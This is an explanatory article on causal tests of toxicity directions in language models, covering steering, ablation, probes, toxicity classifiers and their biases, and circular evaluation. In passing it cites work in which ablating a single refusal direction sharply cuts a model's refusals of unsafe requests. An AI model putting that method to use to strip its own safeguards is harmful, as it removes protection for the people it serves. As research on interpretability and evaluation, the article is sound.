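# Causal tests of toxicity directions in language models

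## What a toxicity direction is and what a causal test must show

A toxicity direction is a vector inside a language model that separates toxic text (insults, threats, obscenity, attacks on groups of people) from other text. Researchers find one by running both kinds of text through the model and comparing the intermediate numbers it computes. They then change those numbers while the model generates text, most often by subtracting a multiple of the direction, and check whether the output becomes less toxic. Automatic classifiers often give the new output a lower toxicity score. The text may be less hostile, but a classifier can also give a low score to text that is equally hostile without the swear words, or that is cheerful, about something else, or incoherent.

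### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Generating text means choosing a token, appending it and running the computation again.

The computation passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 of them. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, 2,304 numbers long in Gemma-2-2B, and this vector is the token's activation. A layer does not replace the activation but adds to it, in two steps:

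x_mid = x + Attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model's computation as follows, and several later papers borrow its formulas for editing that computation. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately. Their outputs are added to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns this sum into scores for the next token.

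Each neuron in an MLP computes a number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. The fixed vector is called the neuron's value vector. Some toxicity experiments edit value vectors instead of the residual stream as a whole.

The experiments are possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream after layer 13, layer 14 processes it exactly as if layer 13 had added it.

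### The difference of means, and how a probe differs from it

The most common toxicity direction is a difference of means:

d = mean(toxic) − mean(non-toxic)

Both means are averages of activations at one chosen layer. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, for example, took 2,000 comments labelled toxic and 2,000 with no toxicity label of any kind from the Jigsaw data, a public collection of online comments, and averaged their activations at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. (Makarov points the vector from toxic to non-toxic and adds it, which comes to the same thing as subtracting d.)

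Subtracting a second mean from the mean activation of toxic texts removes an offset unrelated to toxicity. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) describes an activation as the sum of the feature of interest, an offset common to all activations in the model, and noise particular to the text. Averaging over many texts shrinks the noise but leaves the offset, which is so large that it would make up most of the toxic mean if nothing were subtracted.

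But the subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common on average. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the difference approximately isolates a concept when the other components have similar means in both groups. Toxic and non-toxic comments don't meet this condition, because toxic comments contain more swear words and more anger, and probably differ in subject too. These differences all go into d along with the hostility.

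Paired data can help because differencing cancels whatever the members of a pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If each toxic comment is paired with a polite rewrite, differencing cancels the topic. It probably doesn't cancel swearing, because a polite rewrite normally removes the swear words along with the insult.

The main alternative to the difference of means d is a probe, a linear classifier trained on the same activations. For an activation x, the probe computes w·x plus a constant and classifies the text as toxic if the result is above zero. Its weight vector w can also serve as a direction. While d is the average displacement between the two sets, training chooses w to sort the examples as well as possible, which can tilt w away from the feature.

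*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains the tilt using the example of classifying true and false statements. If truth has a direction, and an unrelated feature has another direction that is not perpendicular to it, variation in the unrelated feature blurs the classification. Training reduces this interference by rotating w, which improves the classifier but means its weights no longer point along the truth direction. In the idealised case of unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, w points along Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes.

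Classification accuracy is a poor guide to how a direction will affect a model's output. *The Geometry of Truth* reports an intervention score on which 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as real true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions computed from statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words, the logistic-regression probe scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. The gap varies between models, and in the larger LLaMA-2-70B it nearly vanished (0.55 against 0.58).

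### Steering and ablation

Steering subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activation during generation:

x → x − αd

The number α sets the strength of the shift. At α = 1, an activation at the toxic mean moves to the non-toxic mean. Every token gets the same shift, including non-toxic tokens.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With d̂ for the direction scaled to length 1:

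x → x − (x·d̂)d̂

The product x·d̂ measures how far the activation x extends along d̂, and ablation sets it to zero. Ablation therefore changes a token's activation more when its component along d̂ is larger, and not at all when that component is zero. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and token position, which also prevents later layers from restoring the component. If d is the difference of means at a given layer, ablation also makes the two means equal there, because they differed by exactly d.

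Steering tests whether moving along the direction is enough to change the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that ablation suggests necessity only for the kinds of input tested, and that steering suggests sufficiency only in a given context, where it may bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature. Subtracting d from toxic contexts shows at most that the move is enough to lower toxicity. To show that the direction is enough to produce toxicity, one has to add it to harmless contexts and get hostile text.

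Both tests can mislead. If a model carries the same information along several directions, ablating one may not remove the behaviour, making that direction look less important than it is. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) favours steering in both directions. For example, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ablated a direction computed from refusals of unsafe requests. Refusals of unsafe requests fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in other categories, such as those too incomplete to answer.

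Ablation can also break the model. It sets the activation's component along the direction to zero, but ordinary non-toxic text may have a component some distance from zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that nothing guarantees the edited activation is meaningful, and reports that one model produced nonsense as a result.

Successful steering does not establish what the vector represents. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that steering establishes a control handle, meaning that changing the vector changes the output, but the vector may mix several concepts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that, for an edit at one layer, infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour.

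Random directions of the same size are the standard control. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a sentiment axis from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy at classifying sentiment by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested. The effect was therefore not the general damage that removing any direction might cause. For toxicity this control is necessary but weak, because a direction that captures only swearing would also have a larger effect than a random one.

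### Why separating two sets of text is not enough

Even if d separates toxic from non-toxic comments perfectly, the model may not use d when it writes toxic text. The separation is measured on the model's activations as it processes text that someone else wrote. Predicting the next word of a comment requires information about its tone, subject, vocabulary and spelling, and any of these that differs between the two sets will help to separate them. Only an intervention can show whether the component along d also affects the model's choice of words.

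Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an extreme case outside toxicity. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly. When they added it during generation to make the model decline the invented questions, the model declined fewer of them and fabricated more answers.

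Another detecting direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, separated the questions about as well but lay at about 83 degrees to the difference of means. A family of directions, rather than a single one, therefore detects invented names. Pushing hard along the vocabulary direction lowered fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, but removing it left the predicted next token essentially unchanged. These results roughly fit sufficiency without necessity, though the removal test measured only the next token, not whole answers.

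Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar result within a single probe. They split a truth probe into smaller features and removed groups of them while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answered true-or-false questions under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that both carried heavy weight in the probe and strongly influenced the model's answer, as measured by its sensitivity to them, flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that only carried heavy weight in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flip only if the model still produced a valid "True" or "False". This precaution is important in toxicity tests because broken text can be mistaken for improved text.

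Separation still has some value as evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along the difference of means. Clear separation is therefore a reason to test a direction by steering with it, but it can't replace that test.

### Four explanations of a lower score

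Suppose a researcher subtracts d and the average toxicity score falls. At least four things could explain the drop, possibly several at once.

Researchers want the intervention to reduce hostility itself. If it does, contempt and threats should become rarer even among outputs that had no swear words to begin with, and people who rate hostility directly should find less of it. The subject should mostly stay the same, since one can disagree with someone without abusing them. Adding d to harmless prompts should produce contempt, not just profanity.

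**Less swearing.** The model uses fewer of the words that toxicity scorers weight heavily but expresses the same attitude. Almost all of the fall in the score should then come from outputs that would have contained swear words or slurs, and blocking a list of words should lower the score nearly as much. Implicit toxicity, meaning hostile or demeaning text without such words, should stay about as common as before or even increase.

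Individual outputs can be hard to classify. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) includes an example in which the prompt swears at a named woman. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B continued by accusing her of stealing from customers. With steering, it said she should report herself to HR and check her biases. A language model judge rated the toxicity 1.8 without steering and 0.8 with it, on a scale from 0 to 2. The steered continuation is no longer abusive but still attacks her, and I don't think the ratings alone show how much the hostility decreased.

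Intervening on the toxicity direction d might lower toxicity only by making the output more positive or changing its topic. Toxic comments are mostly negative, so d probably overlaps with whatever direction carries sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports evidence that such a direction seems to exist: ablating a single direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on a sentiment test. If this explanation is right, neutral prompts should also produce warmer text, a direction built from praise and complaint should lower toxicity about as well as d, and the output should drift away from the prompt.

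Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) show in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that such a vector can have little to do with toxicity. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations, and the model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector built from sentences about weddings made the model talk about weddings. In their toxicity test on OPT, an older open model from Meta, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but it also lowered a measure of relevance to the prompt from 0.369 to 0.329.

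Steering can change toxicity at least partly independently of sentiment. Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small towards either "loving" text or ordinary non-toxic comments and scored sentiment and toxicity with separate classifiers. Steering towards the non-toxic comments lowered toxicity without raising sentiment much.

A large enough push in almost any direction will garble the output, which can lower the toxicity score because garbled text contains few recognisable insults. If this explains the drop, fluency should fall along with toxicity, and pushes of the same size in random directions should also lower the score. Reversing the original push should lower it too, whereas it should raise the score if d controls hostility.

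The usual check is perplexity, which measures how poorly a second language model predicts the text. A model stuck in a loop can still do well on this check because repetitive text is very predictable, so Makarov also measures the share of distinct four-word sequences in each output. In one of Saadatinia and colleagues' examples, a violent threat turned into a remark about "two new recruits" and diplomacy. The toxicity rating fell from 2.0 to 0.0, while the fluency rating was 0.12 out of 2 both before and after. The toxicity rating alone would not show that the topic had changed or that the text was poor.

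### An invented example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how far a score can mislead even when the text stays fluent and on topic. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, hostility and swearing, and the output text contains exactly the amount of each that the activation specifies. Toxic texts average 0.9 on hostility and 0.7 on swearing, while non-toxic texts average 0 and 0.05. The difference of means is d = (0.9, 0.65).

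Suppose a scorer computes 0.2 × hostility + 0.8 × swearing. The average toxic text scores 0.18 + 0.56 = 0.74. The table compares this scorer with one that swaps the weights.

| Edit to the average toxic text | Hostility | Swearing | Score, mostly swearing | Score, mostly hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Subtract all of d | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Subtract only the swearing part | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
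| Subtract only the hostility part | 0 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Subtracting all of d lowers the first scorer's score by 0.70. Removing only the swearing part lowers it by 0.52, about 74% of the full drop, although the text is just as hostile as before. The same edit produces only about 15% of the full drop on the second scorer. A researcher with only the first scorer would see the score drop from 0.74 to 0.22 and could easily report that the direction controls toxicity.

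Ablation in this toy case moves the average toxic text and the average non-toxic text to the same point, about −0.02 on hostility and 0.03 on swearing. Negative hostility has no meaning here, and the error is tiny only because the invented non-toxic mean is so close to zero. Real activations have a large common offset, so the error can be much bigger.

The example is also simpler than a real model because we know what each coordinate represents. In a real model, d is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. To find out how much of its effect comes from swearing, a researcher has to build a separate swearing direction, collect hostile text without swear words, or have the outputs rated by a scorer that doesn't rely on swear words. The last option is hard because many toxicity scorers were trained on the same labelled comments used to find the direction.

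## How toxicity is scored and how a test becomes circular

Researchers usually score steered outputs with a toxicity classifier, and most of the common ones come from one labelling project. Google's Jigsaw unit had crowd workers rate online comments and trained a classifier, Perspective API, on the ratings. It later published large sets of rated comments, which other developers used to train their own classifiers. A direction built from those comments can therefore share the mistakes of the classifier that scores its effects.

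### Who rated the comments and what "toxic" meant

Perspective API is a free web service that scores text for toxicity between 0 and 1. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews, documentation and public code to piece together how Jigsaw built it. Workers on the platform Crowdflower read comments, some from Wikipedia discussion pages, without seeing the surrounding conversation. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label.

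Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions for the workers who labelled comments joined the two conditions with "or", so a comment could count as toxic just for being rude. Toxicity and swearing therefore overlap partly by definition. Swearing that targets nobody can be rude without being hostile, and a worker who labelled it toxic was following the instructions. A direction built from such labels should partly represent swearing even if every label is accurate.

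The score estimates how likely a reader is to call the text toxic, not how severe the text is. In an example from Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. A death threat could score only slightly higher. If steering lowers a score from 0.8 to 0.4, the classifier predicts that half as many readers would find the text toxic, but the text could be much less hostile or just more ambiguous.

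Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it, meaning that Jigsaw adjusted the raw output to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that half the texts Jigsaw used for this were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary writing. On such a set, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 1 text in 25 is toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/24, which gives a probability of about 14%. This correction doesn't change how texts rank against each other, but it undermines the common practice of treating every text above 0.5 as probably toxic.

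### Detoxify and the RoBERTa classifiers

Jigsaw also ran three public competitions on Kaggle between 2018 and 2020, and the Jigsaw comments used in steering experiments come from these. The 2018 competition used Wikipedia comments. The 2019 competition used about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that, according to Jigsaw, shut down in 2017. The 2020 competition combined the two sources. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that most of the Civil Comments had 3 to 10 raters each. A comment that 7 out of 10 raters call toxic gets a target of 70%.

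The content-moderation company Unitary found that none of the competitors had released their trained models, according to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, so it trained and released its own as Detoxify. Hanu's *Detoxify* describes one model for each competition. The toxic-bert model is BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned on the 2018 Wikipedia comments. The "unbiased" model is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on Civil Comments, and the multilingual model uses both sources. Several steering papers use another RoBERTa classifier, from the research group s-nlp. Its training data combines the English parts of all three Jigsaw sets, around two million comments, according to s-nlp's *Toxicity Classification Model*.

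These classifiers do well on comments like those they learned from. The s-nlp classifier has an AUC of 0.98 on the 2018 test set, so a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one 98% of the time. Classifiers can do less well on text written by a language model. Perspective's scores agreed with Gehman and colleagues' own judgements on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 passages written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

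People also disagree about toxicity. In the panel study *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments, for example about whether they belonged on any online platform. Even a perfect scorer would therefore require a choice about whose opinions to predict.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its metrics

Gehman and colleagues built the most common test set. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each sentence in half. They used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt and scored it separately. They counted prompts that scored at least 0.5 as toxic, which gave about 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones. A model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and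 Perspective scores the continuations without the prompt.

Expected maximum toxicity averages the worst continuation of each prompt:

EMT = (1/N) Σ_p max_i t(c_{p,i})

Here N is the number of prompts, t is the scorer, and c_{p,i} is the i-th continuation of prompt p. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones, with toxicity probabilities of 0.88 and 0.48, respectively.

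Toxicity probability is the fraction of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. GPT-2 scores 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a chance of about 2.6% per continuation would produce this score, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. With 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, the same model would score about 0.23.

This affects one of the best-known results in the original paper. PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier's gradients to adjust GPT-2's hidden activations as it writes, and so a forerunner of activation steering, lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17. But PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from having fewer chances to fail. (Real prompts differ in risk, which makes the effect of the missing draws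 smaller than in the calculation above.)

Toxicity probability also saturates. With 25 attempts, halving the risk per continuation from 20% to 10% lowers it only from 99.6% to 92.8%. Recent work still reports scores in this range, such as the 99.5% for Mistral 7B on toxic prompts in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026). Average toxicity, the mean score over all continuations of all prompts, is easier to interpret in a steering experiment because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of attempts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports it alongside the two older metrics.

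### Swear words, identity terms and dialect

Hanu warns that Detoxify is likely to classify a comment with swearing or insults as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent, even if the comment is a self-deprecating joke. Perspective's main score seems to have a milder form of the same problem. Jigsaw's documentation, as repeated in the manual of the *perspective package*, recommends a separate "severe toxicity" score, which it describes as much less sensitive to positive uses of curse words.

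An experiment by Gehman and colleagues helps show how much of the score a fixed list of bad words can explain. They blocked GPT-2 from writing any word on a public list of profanity and slurs by setting the probability of those words to zero. With 25 continuations per prompt, toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. Further training on non-toxic web text instead lowered it to 0.59, so most of that improvement probably didn't come from avoiding the listed words. The filter may still understate the role of vocabulary, because the list is incomplete and a model that can't write one insult may write another.

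Words for groups of people can raise the score too. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. Dixon, Li and colleagues trace this kind of error to imbalances in the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). They measured it by putting 51 identity terms into the same toxic and non-toxic template sentences and comparing the scores. An audit described in Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* found that raters had labelled most training comments containing identity terms as toxic. People do attack minorities online, so each label could be correct, and the classifier would still learn that the word "gay" predicts toxicity.

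To fix this, Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles containing the terms as non-toxic examples until the proportions matched the rest of the data. Rieder and Skop say this worked well for the chosen terms, but they question how anyone should choose them.

Dialect causes a similar error. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) cite 2019 work by Sap and colleagues showing that classifiers on average give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues then tested how this affects the evaluation of a language model by prompting it with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. By Perspective's scores, the model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after the African-American English tweets and 0.59 after the White-aligned ones. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10.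 The human samples were small (100 per setting), so they can't rule out a modest gap, but they don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

Scorers also miss hostility that has none of the usual vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, and one in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. (The reverse can happen between languages as well: Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic.)

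A difference of means taken from the same comments will probably contain these associations too. If comments that mention gay people are overrepresented in the toxic set, subtracting d would make the model mention gay people less often, and a scorer with the same bias would rate its output as less toxic.

### Human ratings after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues examined what happens when interventions push the automatic score very low. They tested three methods, alone and in combination, on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first removed web pages with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 from the training data. The second, output filtering, generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none passed. The third was PPLM. The strictest data filter combined with output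 filtering cut toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones.

The human evaluation used 300 samples per setting. Strongly detoxified models rarely produce high-scoring continuations, so these were deliberately oversampled, and the averages were weighted to correct for this. At least three people, from a pool of 49, read each prompt with its continuation and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. "Toxic" and "very toxic" counted as 1, "not toxic" as 0, and "not sure" answers were dropped. Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

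Human ratings broadly confirmed the improvement, since methods with lower average Perspective scores also had lower average human toxicity ratings. But human raters considered most of the strongly detoxified models' continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless, and this discrepancy grew as the intervention became stronger. After the strictest data filtering, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

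The share of correct flags can fall even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, and that a classifier flags 90% of toxic continuations and 2% of harmless ones. It flags 90 toxic continuations and 18 harmless ones, so 83% of the flags are correct. If an intervention then reduces the number of toxic continuations to 10, the classifier flags 9 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so only 31% of the flags are correct. The measured toxicity rate falls from 10.8% to 2.9%, which understates the tenfold improvement.

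Beyond that point, the easiest way to lower the score further is to eliminate harmless texts that the classifier scores as toxic. An intervention that stops the model from writing the word "gay" will do this. Welbl and colleagues found signs of such a side effect when data filtering made the model worse at predicting text in general, but more so for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English. Human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt showed little of this harm, differing from those for the original model by at most 4%.

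A drop in toxicity from 40% to 20% after steering is easier to trust than a drop from 2% to 1%. At the lower rates, someone has to read the flagged outputs to check the result.

### Degrees of circularity

A test is circular when the direction and the scorer share labels, data or a model, so that some of their agreement is built in. Hartmann and colleagues describe how this became common with Perspective. Researchers used its scores to label training data, trained classifiers and detoxification methods on those labels, and then measured success with Perspective again. A classifier or method that had learned Perspective's errors would score better for repeating them.

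The direction and the toxicity score are most closely connected when the same classifier labels the data used to find the direction and scores the steered output. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) did this in the main toxicity test of their steering method, LocUS. They sampled completions from the unsteered model, labelled them with the s-nlp RoBERTa classifier, and computed differences of means from up to 512 toxic completions and an equal number of non-toxic ones. They also extracted about 140 words whose frequency differed most between the two groups, and restricted steering to directions tied to those words in the model's output vocabulary. They then used the same classifier to help select the steering strength on separate validation prompts and to measure the final toxicity rate.

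Using the same classifier to build the word list and score the results makes it particularly hard to separate hostility from vocabulary. If the classifier relies on certain words, those words will be common in the completions it labels toxic and will enter the word list. Steering will then suppress them, and the classifier will report less toxicity. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only to properties that show up in word choice. They tested on held-out prompts, which rules out an effect limited to the prompts used for fitting, but any bias in the classifier would affect the held-out prompts too.

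Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe for training instead of steering. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, reply to toxic comments, labelled 500 replies with a RoBERTa classifier that they credit to Detoxify, and trained a probe on the model's layer-20 activations. They then used the probe to pick the least and most toxic of five candidate replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and trained the model to favor the least toxic reply over the most toxic. They measured the trained model's toxicity with the same RoBERTa classifier.

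In their baseline, the classifier picked the replies itself, and the toxicity rate fell from 0.23 to 0.11. With the probe it fell to 0.14, so the probe reproduced about three quarters of the classifier's effect. The rates come from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the difference of 0.03 is three replies. Wehner and Fritz were mainly asking whether a probe still detects toxicity after a model has been trained against it, and used toxicity as a convenient test case.

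The direction and the scorer are less closely linked when people labelled the data for the direction but the scorer was trained on the same comments. Tallini and colleagues also ran this version, fitting everything except the steering strength on Jigsaw comments. The labels no longer came from the classifier used for scoring, but s-nlp had trained that classifier on the Jigsaw datasets. Any quirk in how the raters treated swearing or identity terms could have affected both the steering vectors and the scorer.

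Sometimes the model that filters outputs and the model that scores them share only a definition of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues avoided using Perspective for both jobs by training a separate BERT classifier on Civil Comments to do the filtering. Both models still rest on ratings collected under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so agreement between them shows that each has learned that definition. Even the study's human raters worked from an adapted version of Perspective's instructions, though they could still recognise a harmless sentence about gay people. It is also hard to rule out that the two models share training data, since Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw did not document Perspective's data sources.

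Finally, an intervention may have no known connection to the scorer. Gehman and colleagues took their blocked words from a public list, not from Perspective's labels. Turner and colleagues built a steering vector from the words "Love" and "Hate", without toxicity labels. This removes the circularity but not the confound, because a word list and a classifier can both focus on swearing even if neither was derived from the other.

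| What intervention and scorer share | Intervention | Scorer | Toxicity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Tallini and colleagues: steering fitted on the model's own completions (Mistral-7B) | s-nlp RoBERTa | 0.237 → 0.020 |
| The classifier | Wehner and Fritz: training with one probe | Detoxify RoBERTa | 0.23 → 0.14 |
| The comments | Tallini and colleagues: steering fitted on Jigsaw comments (Mistral-7B) | s-nlp RoBERTa | 0.237 → 0.036 |
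| The labelling tradition | Welbl and colleagues: output filter trained on Civil Comments | Perspective | 0.87 → 0.31 |
| Nothing known | Gehman and colleagues: blocked word list | Perspective | 0.88 → 0.81 |

The first three rows give the share of outputs classified as toxic, while the last two give the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 on toxic prompts. The interventions also differ, so the smaller effect at the bottom of the table doesn't measure how much circularity inflates the others. The two LocUS results are the closest to a fair comparison. Replacing the classifier's labels with human ones changed the result little for Mistral-7B. In a DeepSeek model, the toxicity rate was lower with the human-labelled Jigsaw comments (0.003 against 0.026). LocUS therefore doesn't need the scorer's own labels to work, but the scorer and the Jigsaw raters could still share a bias.

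A circular test can still show that the direction affects what the model writes. The score depends only on the output, so if it drops well beyond sampling noise, the text must have changed. But the test doesn't show whether the text became less hostile or just used fewer of the words usually associated with hostility, or how large the change would seem to a reader.

Sharing a classifier does not guarantee a good result. Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS with inference-time intervention, an older method that steers the attention heads whose activations best predict the toxicity label. With the same labels and scorer as LocUS, inference-time intervention raised the DeepSeek model's toxicity rate from 0.241 to 0.332. This failure is informative even in a circular test, because the shared classifier should, if anything, have made success more likely. Circular tests are also useful for comparing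 methods that depend equally on the scorer. LocUS beat ordinary difference-of-means steering on all three smaller models when both used Jigsaw comments, but its restriction to characteristic words may give it an extra advantage with a scorer that relies on those words.

### Perspective's updates and shutdown

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Their main complaint about reliability is that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers that researchers could cite or return to. The paper argues a position and reports no new tests of Perspective. They note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be no better.

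Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average prompt score from 0.29 to 0.19, although the text was identical. By comparison, Turner and colleagues reported a drop of 0.022 from steering OPT.

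Such drift matters when someone copies the baseline from an older paper, which was common, but not when a researcher scores steered and unsteered outputs on the same day. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Scores for other methods changed by different amounts, so no single correction would have made the old and new numbers comparable. In HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd in the ranking by share of toxic outputs.

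Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare new scorers with Perspective after it closes. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

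The archive can't score new text. Anyone who repeats a steering experiment will get different outputs, because sampling is random and models and software change, so they will need a different scorer. If the effect then turns out smaller, the cause could be the new scorer or a weakness in the original result. If the original researchers saved their outputs, scoring both sets with the new scorer at least puts them on one scale, but if they published only averages, nobody will be able to check the scores again.

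Open classifiers such as Detoxify and the s-nlp model are the obvious replacements for Perspective. Anyone can download them and keep a fixed copy, which makes results easier to replicate. The exact copy matters, because Hanu warns that the Detoxify models on the Hugging Face website give different results from those in the Detoxify library. But these classifiers learned from the public Jigsaw comments, and so did many toxicity directions. After the switch, a direction and the classifier that scores it can therefore share training data as well as a labelling tradition. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. They also ask researchers who use a language model as the scorer to publish its prompt and settings.

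## Subtracting toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Value vectors are fixed model weights that an MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas a difference of means or a probe comes from running labelled comments through a model. In GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, some value vectors promote swear words and others promote insults such as "hypocritical". Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations lowers the toxicity score of its output by about a third. But most of the evidence would look much the same if the model had stopped swearing without becoming less toxic in other ways.

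### How a value vector promotes words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, show how a single neuron can affect the model's choice of words. An MLP multiplies the incoming activation x by a matrix, applies a simple function f to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each row of the first matrix belongs to one neuron and is called its key vector, k. The multiplication gives each neuron the number x·k, which is large when the activation points the same way as the key, and f turns this number into the neuron's activity m:

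mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

Multiplying the activities by the other matrix means scaling each neuron's value vector v by its activity and adding up the results. Leaving out constant terms,

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, so about 98,000 value vectors in total.

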